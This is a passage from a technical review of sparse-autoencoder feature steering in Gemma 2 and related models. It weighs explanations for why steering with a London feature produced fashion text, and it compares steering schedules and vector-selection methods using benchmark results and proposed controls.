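The fashion theme could come from the feature, from the SAE-TS vector or from the model's processing after layer 12. The explanations below that are marked as inferences follow from how steering and SAE-TS work, but neither paper tests them.

| Explanation | Source of the fashion theme | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited meaning | Predecessors of the London feature | Claim by Laptev and colleagues |
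| Polysemantic feature or poor label | Texts that activate the London feature | Possibility raised by the same researchers |
| Later associations | Layers 13 to 25 | Inference |
| Token statistics | Words that gain most from strong steering | Inference |
| Training of the effect matrix | The London column or the correction | Inference |

**Inherited meaning.** If the decoder vector encodes fashion, steering with it should produce some text about fashion, but the samples contain none. The score of 0.0061 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge rated only whether the text was about London, so a text about fashion in Milan would have scored zero. The decoder vector may also make the text incoherent before any theme can appear.

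Neuronpedia lists the tokens that the decoder vector promotes most under the logit lens. They include "London" in several spellings, the French and Spanish name "Londres", and "derry", presumably from Londonderry. None of the top ten is a fashion word. This is only slight evidence that the fashion meaning isn't inherited, because steering with the same vector doesn't produce "London" either.

The list and the steering result are easier to reconcile if feature 14455 mainly detects London in the input, like the features with high input scores and low output scores that Arad and colleagues found.

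The feature may be polysemantic or poorly labelled. It may be active on texts about fashion as well as London, or mostly on London texts of a particular kind. The phrase "associated contexts" in its label would cover either case. A label can also be more specific than the feature. In Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia labels feature 6915 as references to London, its neighbourhoods and landmarks, but Chalnev and colleagues describe it as covering large cities in general.

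This explanation could account for the fashion text even though the text came from SAE-TS. The London column predicts how much the output will activate feature 14455, so SAE-TS steers towards text that activates the feature as much as possible. If the feature is especially active on London fashion, SAE-TS would favour fashion. A large sample of the texts that activate the feature would show whether it is. The feature is active on 0.115% of tokens, or about one in 870, so there should be plenty of examples.

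The vector might contain London but not fashion, and later layers might add the association. Later layers process every steering vector, so their involvement alone doesn't show whether the fashion component was already present at layer 12. Researchers could steer towards London while suppressing fashion features at layer 13 and beyond, and see at which layers suppression stops the fashion theme.

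**Token statistics at high strength.** Fashion words may gain more from the steering vector than "London" does, as in the three-token example. But in the output, fashion appeared alongside London instead of replacing it, and the behavioural score stayed above 0.9. This explanation also leaves open why fashion words gained so much.

**Themes from the effect matrix.** SAE-TS may have brought in fashion when it learned which directions produce London text. If the training vectors $x_k$ point evenly in all directions, fitting the matrix by least squares makes the column for feature $j$ proportional to

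$$\sum_k (y_{kj}-\bar y_j)\,x_k ,$$

where $y_{kj}$ is the effect of vector $k$ on feature $j$ and $\bar y_j$ is the average effect. The column is then a weighted sum of training directions, and directions that led to more London text than average have positive weights.

In an invented example, three perpendicular training directions correspond to a London detector, fashion weeks and British newspapers. Steering with them raises the London feature by 0, 0.8 and 0.6 respectively, relative to the average. The London column is then 0.8 times the fashion direction plus 0.6 times the newspaper direction, so it has a cosine of 0.8 with the fashion direction and 0 with the London detector's own decoder vector. Steering along this column would produce London text through subjects in which London often comes up, mainly fashion.

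The real column must combine many more directions, probably including some that write "London" directly. But the example shows how a vector aimed at London could have a fashion component even if the London feature's decoder vector has none.

The kind of text may matter too. The effect on a feature is its average activation over all positions, so text that repeats "London" many times tends to get a high value. Event listings and design magazines do this because they keep naming the city, the gallery and the local designer. One sample at 160 has "London" twice and "the city" once in a single sentence.

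The correction may also contribute. When Chalnev and colleagues steered with $-Mb$ alone at a coefficient of 100, almost every continuation contained a proper noun. One of their four samples is about a film and another about a music video "Shot in London". Coherence rose to 0.72 at a coefficient of 60 before falling, although the researchers suspect the judge may simply have favoured text with proper nouns. Since the correction is the same for every target, it can't explain why London turned to fashion. It might give all SAE-TS text a slight lean towards the arts and media, which the London column then narrowed to fashion and exhibitions.

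The work of Soo and colleagues may show a trace of this. They built a vector for love from the same matrix and correction, and one of its samples is an effusive passage about the wedding photos of "Justin and Hailey". But the topic of love could easily lead to celebrity weddings without the correction.

Several of these explanations can be true together. The effect matrix seems the most likely source of the fashion theme, because that would explain why the theme appeared with SAE-TS but not in the decoder samples. The growing gain of fashion words would then explain why the theme took over at high coefficients. This judgement rests on a small number of samples, and a clear fashion component in the decoder vector would be a good reason to reverse it.

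### The wedding and religion graphs

Laptev and colleagues give two more examples in which a flow graph seems to explain the effects of steering. When they steered with the wedding feature, words about ceremonies became more common. The feature's graph begins with official meetings and agreements and turns to weddings and marriage in its second half. They suggest that the ceremonial words come from the earlier official context, since a marriage is also an official procedure.

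The feature's label already mentions "marriage ceremonies", so we don't need earlier layers to explain the ceremonial words. Official meetings and agreements would more naturally lead to contracts, signatures or government business. None of the ten largest effects that Chalnev and colleagues measured for the same feature involves agreements or official procedures.

In the other example, steering with feature 5483, labelled "spiritual themes related to faith and divine authority", could shift the output towards biblical text. Its flow graph had related features in earlier layers. Biblical text is an obvious result of amplifying a feature with that label, so the graph adds little to the label. Some of the experiments also steered the matched features in earlier layers. If the biblical text came from those runs, steering the earlier features may have produced it directly, in which case it would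 be little evidence of what the layer 12 feature contains.

These two graphs don't have the mismatch in the London case, because Laptev and colleagues steered with decoder vectors. But in all three cases they already knew the output when they interpreted the graph, which made a connection easy to find. Suppose an unrelated label has a 10% chance of seeming relevant to a given theme. With 12 independent labels, the chance that at least one seems relevant is $1-0.9^{12}$, or 72%.

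A fashion theme that runs through several layers is more convincing than a single fashion label, but perhaps only slightly, because the labels in a chain are not independent. The algorithm looks for a similar feature at every step, so a chain that enters a group of fashion features will tend to stay there. Five fashion labels in a row may therefore reflect little more than one coincidence.

### A test that could decide

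For the London feature alone, a few inexpensive measurements would narrow the possibilities:

- the cosine between the SAE-TS vector and the decoder vector
- the cosines of both with fashion features at layer 12
- the output from the London column without the correction
- the output from the decoder vector with the correction
- the share of fashion texts among the passages that activate feature 14455

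If the London column produces fashion on its own and overlaps little with the decoder vector, the effect matrix is probably the source. If removing the component of $s$ along $d$ eliminates fashion but leaves London, the inherited-meaning explanation would be much more plausible.

Testing whether flow graphs explain steering in general would require many features, with the predictions fixed before anyone steers the model. Researchers could pick 200 layer 12 features at random from those whose decoder vectors have a visible effect on the output, which would exclude the London feature. For each one, they would build a flow graph by a fixed rule and give only the labels of its predecessors to someone who doesn't know the feature, who would write down which themes to expect. A second person would delete any theme already implied by the feature's own label, so that "biblical text" would not count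 as a success for a feature about faith.

The researchers would then steer with both the decoder vector and the SAE-TS vector at several strengths. Matching the two vectors by how much they raise the loss would be fairer than matching them by their coefficients. Blinded judges would read the steered text and choose the best match from five predictions, one from the feature's own graph and four from the graphs of other features. Random guessing would pick the correct prediction for about 40 of the 200 features and would be unlikely to do so for 52 or more.

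Another necessary control is a shuffled graph, which would replace the best match at each layer with a random feature from the same layer. This would keep the typical labels of early and late layers but remove the connection to the target. A different baseline would use the labels of the feature's nearest neighbours at layer 12. If these labels predict the steered text as well as the flow graph does, tracing the feature back through twelve layers does not improve the prediction.

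If the real graphs outperformed both baselines with the decoder vector, that would support the claim that a feature carries the meaning of its predecessors. If they did so only with SAE-TS, that would suggest that the graphs reflect the kinds of text that activate a feature, since SAE-TS is designed to produce such text. If they did no better than shuffled graphs, the fashion features in the London graph would most likely be a coincidence.

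## Steering several layers and choosing better vectors

If a flow graph shows how a concept develops, steering the features along it should control the model better than steering a single feature. Choosing vectors and features by their measured effects should also improve steering, if those effects describe a feature better than its label does. Researchers have tried both approaches, mostly on Gemma 2 models.

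### Spreading one coefficient over several layers

Laptev and colleagues chose a few features for a theme, built a flow graph from each, and kept the matched features whose labels still fitted the theme. They then compared per-layer steering, which changes only the features at one layer $l$, with cumulative steering, which changes the features at every layer from 0 to $l$.

Cumulative steering needs a coefficient for each layer, and a schedule derives them all from one number $c$. The exponential schedule is

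$$c_l = c\,e^{\beta l} .$$

With $\beta = -0.05$, the value they used, the coefficient falls by about 5% per layer. The linear schedule moves in equal steps from $c$ at the graph's first layer to a final value $c^*$ at its last:

$$c_l = c + (c^*-c)\,\frac{l-l_{\text{start}}}{l_{\text{end}}-l_{\text{start}}} .$$

They set $c^* = 1$. Both settings came from reading a small batch of test completions. A constant schedule uses $c$ at every layer.

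For an invented graph that covers layers 6 to 12, with $c = 10$, the schedules give these coefficients:

| Layer | Constant | Exponential | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 7.4 | 10 |
| 8 | 10 | 6.7 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.1 | 4 |
| 12 | 10 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Sum over all seven layers | 70 | 44.9 | 38.5 |

The sum matters because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers add. If all seven vectors pointed the same way and the blocks did not react to them, the exponential schedule would move the state by about 45 by the end of layer 12. If the vectors were perpendicular, it would move the state by 17. Steering layer 12 alone at a coefficient of 10 moves it by only 10. Cumulative steering therefore makes a smaller change at most layers but a larger one overall, unless the experimenter lowers $c$ to compensate. (The real coefficients differ somewhat from these, because Laptev and colleagues also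 used folding to adjust for each feature's typical activation.)

A schedule can also run over the generated tokens. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language*, used

$$c_t = \frac{c}{(1+\omega t)^k} ,$$

where $t$ counts the tokens generated so far, and $\omega$ and $k$ set how fast the coefficient falls. On maths problems in Gemma 2 2B, the coefficient started at 600 and fell to about 1 within eight or nine tokens. This was enough to start a step-by-step solution, whereas a constant coefficient often made the model repeat a word such as "Since". Xie also rescaled each steered state to its original length. A token schedule limits how long the steering lasts, but a layer schedule keeps steering every token.

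### Suppressing one theme and activating four

For suppression, Laptev and colleagues chose the theme "Scientific concepts and entities" and ten starting features, one at layer 3 and the rest at layers 18 to 24. The model continued the prompt "I think that the biggest problem of contemporary theoretical physics is" for up to 96 tokens. GPT-4o mini rated each text from 0 to 5 for coherence and for the presence of the theme. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score was

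$$(1-\text{behavioural})\times\text{coherence} .$$

Suppressing the features from the flow graphs scored higher than suppressing only the ten starting features. Cumulative suppression did better than single-layer suppression, and its results depended less on the exact strength. Laptev and colleagues suggest that removing a topic early lets later layers recover ordinary language, and that several small changes disturb the state less than one large one.

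The ten starting features already span seven layers, so this baseline doesn't isolate the benefit of using several layers. The flow graphs also added features, and suppressing more physics features should remove more physics regardless of how they were found. A continuation can score well while ignoring the prompt. For example, a fluent one about university budgets would score close to 1, even though a user who asked about theoretical physics would probably want some physics.

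For activation, they started from four layer 12 features that Chalnev and colleagues had used: anger and frustration, mental health, weddings, and religion. The model continued the prompt "I think" for up to 36 tokens. Cumulative steering typically strengthened the theme but could make the text less coherent. For some themes, steering a layer other than 12 gave the best results.

The judge's instructions were to give credit for any explainable connection between a text and the theme, which may have favoured the flow graphs. For the history of Rome, for example, a text with a lot of Latin or Italian would score highly. Features in earlier layers are often more loosely connected to the theme, so a stricter judge might have given less credit to text produced by steering them.

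In a smaller experiment, Laptev and colleagues activated the theme "Research methodology and experimentation" on the physics prompt. Steering matched features at layer 5 gave the best result. This looks like good evidence for flow graphs, because the ten starting features were all at layers 12 to 25. But the researchers warn that they did not tune the settings properly, so better tuning might lead to a different conclusion.

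The schedule may have favoured layer 5. Per-layer steering used $c = 8$ and $\beta = -0.05$, so the coefficient was 6.2 at layer 5 and only 2.4 at layer 24. The difference is probably larger relative to the hidden states, because their norms tend to grow in later layers. Cumulative steering used $c = 3$ and $\beta = -0.25$, so the coefficient was 0.86 at layer 5 and 0.007 at layer 24. Cumulative steering up to layer 24 was therefore almost the same as steering only the first ten or so layers.

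### A control for the flow graph

If steering along a flow graph works better than steering one feature, this may be because the matched features carry the theme, or because spreading a push over many layers helps with any suitable vector. To separate these explanations, researchers could add the layer 12 feature's own decoder vector at every layer of the graph, using the same schedule. This control spreads the push in the same way but uses no information about the feature's predecessors.

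If the matched features steer better than the repeated vector, the flow graph is useful for choosing steering vectors. The advantage should be largest where the direction changes most between layers. A matched feature with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the original vector is nearly identical to it, so there is little to gain from switching, but at 0.5 the choice should matter.

A second control would steer along a shuffled graph, to measure the effect that any disturbance spread across the model's layers would have. The experimenter should again compare all versions at strengths that raise the loss by the same amount.

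Suppression needs a different control, because rescaling depends on which features are active. A natural control is to suppress other physics features, found by searching the labels at each layer. These should match the flow graph's features in number and have similar activations on the same texts. If suppressing them works equally well, the benefit comes from suppressing many physics features, not from the links between features in the graph.

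### Vectors built from measured effects

Vectors built from measured effects have a clearer advantage over decoder vectors. Chalnev and colleagues compared one such method, SAE-TS, with the feature's decoder vector and a contrastive vector on nine tasks in Gemma 2 2B. The contrastive vector is the difference of means between prompts with and without the target behaviour. The table gives each method's best product of behavioural and coherence scores at any coefficient.

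| Task | Decoder vector | Contrastive vector | SAE-TS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.081 | 0.167 | 0.242 |
| Christian | 0.090 | 0.349 | 0.330 |
| Conspiracy | 0.232 | 0.375 | 0.373 |
| French | 0.059 | 0.268 | 0.319 |
| London | 0.006 | 0.048 | 0.538 |
| Love | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.423 |
| Praise | 0.265 | 0.133 | 0.284 |
| Want to die | 0.065 | 0.128 | 0.187 |
| Wedding | 0.263 | 0.177 | 0.543 |
| **Average** | **0.129** | **0.217** | **0.360** |

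SAE-TS won seven tasks and practically tied on conspiracy. The result does not depend on London, which is an extreme case. Without it, the averages are 0.144, 0.238 and 0.338. These scores are better than they look. Unsteered text scored only 0.64 for coherence, so even a method that always produced the target would probably not score much above 0.7.

The decoder vector and the SAE-TS vector target the same SAE feature, so the gap in their results shows that a feature's decoder vector is often a poor choice for producing text that activates the feature. This supports describing features by their measured effects. It does not show that SAE-TS reveals what the feature contains, because the SAE-TS vector also reflects how other directions affected the text.

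Each SAE-TS vector relies on measurements from 50,000 other vectors, whereas a contrastive vector needs only a set of example prompts. In Gemma 2 9B, SAE-TS again had the best average, but contrastive vectors sometimes did better. All these tests used base models and openings like "I think", so they don't show how well the methods work when a model also has to follow an instruction.

### SAE steering against simple baselines

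AxBench tests steering on instructions. Wu and colleagues used layers 10 and 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concepts for each layer taken from the labels of Gemma Scope features. For methods that learn from examples, they built a training set of 144 texts per concept, half of them containing the concept.

As in the Eiffel Tower experiment, a judge model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these three ratings.

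Prompting, which instructs the model to include the concept, steered best, and fine-tuning came second. SAEs scored below difference-of-means vectors and ReFT-r1, a new method that learns a single vector for both detecting and producing a concept. ReFT-r1 was the only vector-based method competitive with prompting and fine-tuning. SAEs were not competitive at detecting concepts either.

The low steering score reflects both the vectors and the labels. The judge checked the text against the SAE feature's existing label, so a feature that reliably produced text about some other subject when amplified would still count as a failure. AxBench therefore measures whether people can use labelled features for control, not whether the features have coherent effects.

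Jørgensen and Hansen tried to improve the labels. They ran Gemma 2 9B on posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their posts with subjects such as "baseball". For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which a feature was active, and predicted a tag if this share exceeded a threshold. They scored each match between a feature and a tag with a version of F1, which combines the share of predicted posts that really have the tag with the share of tagged posts that were correctly predicted.

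They kept only tags that appeared on at least 50 posts, dropped features with an output score below 0.001, and took the 50 best remaining matches. They then steered with each feature at the strength that worked best for it. For several forums, the average was about as high as LoRA's in the original benchmark, but prompting still did better.

Prompting improved too, perhaps because simple tags are easier to follow than Neuronpedia's labels. Feature steering nearly matched prompting on the concept rating, so most of the remaining gap must come from fluency and following instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model. They failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct well with this method, so the improvement may not extend beyond Gemma.

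Their samples show how much the rating depends on the label. When they amplified a feature tagged "alcohol" and asked how to say good evening in French, the model answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking, which scored well. Amplifying a feature tagged "equipment" filled advice on eco-friendly holidays with tips about shoes. With a "training" feature, the model drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth. The judge gave both of these responses zero for the concept.

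Jørgensen and Hansen list the hypertrophy answer among the benchmark's errors because the text is clearly related to training. But the answer also suggests that the tag is broader than the feature's effect. A label such as "muscle growth" might have earned a higher concept rating with the same steering.

Better labels don't fully explain the improvement. The features Jørgensen and Hansen selected also steered better than random features when both sets kept their old Neuronpedia labels. This held even without the output-score filter, and removing the filter from the full method lowered performance only modestly. So selecting features by the texts that activate them can find ones that steer well.

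The reason may be that Jørgensen and Hansen measured activity over whole posts. Even their lowest threshold required a feature to be active on at least 5% of the tokens, which favours features that stay active throughout a passage and excludes those that respond to one word. The results fit Bhalla and colleagues' suggestion that such persistent features tolerate steering better, though Jørgensen and Hansen did not test it.

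### Choosing features by their effect on the next token

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs with more interpretable features also work better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, covering five designs and six sparsity levels for each of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe a feature from example texts and then predict which unseen texts would activate it. To measure steering, they used the AxBench procedure on 100 features from each SAE.

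They compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation. Ignoring ties, this is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}} .$$

The correlation was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE in a pair also steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active features per token ($\tau = 0.54$), and close to zero or slightly negative for those with 520 or more.

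The researchers then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. The version they adopted uses the change in $-\ln p_{\max}$, where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the most likely token. If amplifying a feature raises $p_{\max}$ from 0.2 to 0.6, $-\ln p_{\max}$ falls from 1.61 to 0.51, a change of −1.10. They ranked features by the size of the change, tested several groups with large changes, and kept the group that steered best.

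| Model | No selection | Selected by output score | Selected by change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report that their confidence measure improves on the output score of Arad and colleagues by 52.52%. That figure matches the average difference, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over no selection. Comparing the scores in the table directly gives an average improvement of about 30%. The confidence measure was better for 12 of the 15 combinations of model and SAE design, but for one design in Gemma 2 9B it scored 0.143 against 0.389 for the output score.

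After selection by confidence, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.082, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.056 to 0.224. At that level, the more interpretable SAE in a pair steers better only about 54% of the time. For Gemma 2 2B alone, the correlation was −0.054.

This doesn't quite show that clear features steer no better than unclear ones, because the study ranked whole SAEs and the interpretability score still described each SAE in general, not the selected features. Scores from smaller groups of features are also noisier, which pushes any correlation towards zero. A more direct test would compare the interpretability and steering scores of the selected features.

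The confidence measure succeeds even though it ignores meaning. It measures only the change in the top token's probability, regardless of whether a feature makes "London" or "fashion" more likely. Yet the judge rated the steered text against a label based on activating texts. So at least part of the poor average without selection probably comes from features that hardly affect the next token, not from features that produce a theme the label doesn't capture.

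Effect-based selection is therefore a reason to measure what a feature does before relying on its label. To show that descriptions written from the output are more accurate, researchers would have to select features by their effect and then rate the same steered texts against both these descriptions and the usual labels. If the output-based descriptions fitted better, the usual labels would be missing part of what these features do.

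Results for some individual features support this. Xie tested Gemma 2 9B on tasks with strict formatting rules. Three features with labels about JSON, a data format, produced correct JSON in 43.9%, 25.6% and 0% of cases. Two other features made the model write in lowercase in 91% and 92% of cases, although their labels had no obvious connection to lowercase. They stood out because they were among the most active features when the prompt asked for lowercase, but not without that instruction. The text that activated them was therefore a better guide to their effect than their labels were.

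The weak link between labels and effects may also depend on how researchers train the SAE. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained an SAE for Pythia-70M, a very small model, with a penalty on large weights. Steering moved the text towards the feature's description in 13.0% of samples, compared with 6.3% without the penalty. The correlation between a feature's interpretability score and its steering success rose from 0.060 to 0.144, which is still weak.

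The penalty also left only 1,699 of the 16,384 features in use, and the researchers think this pruning explains most of the improvement in steering. They could test only the 185 of 300 sampled features that received a valid description. If the other 115 counted as failures, the success rate would be 8.0%, much closer to the ordinary SAE's.
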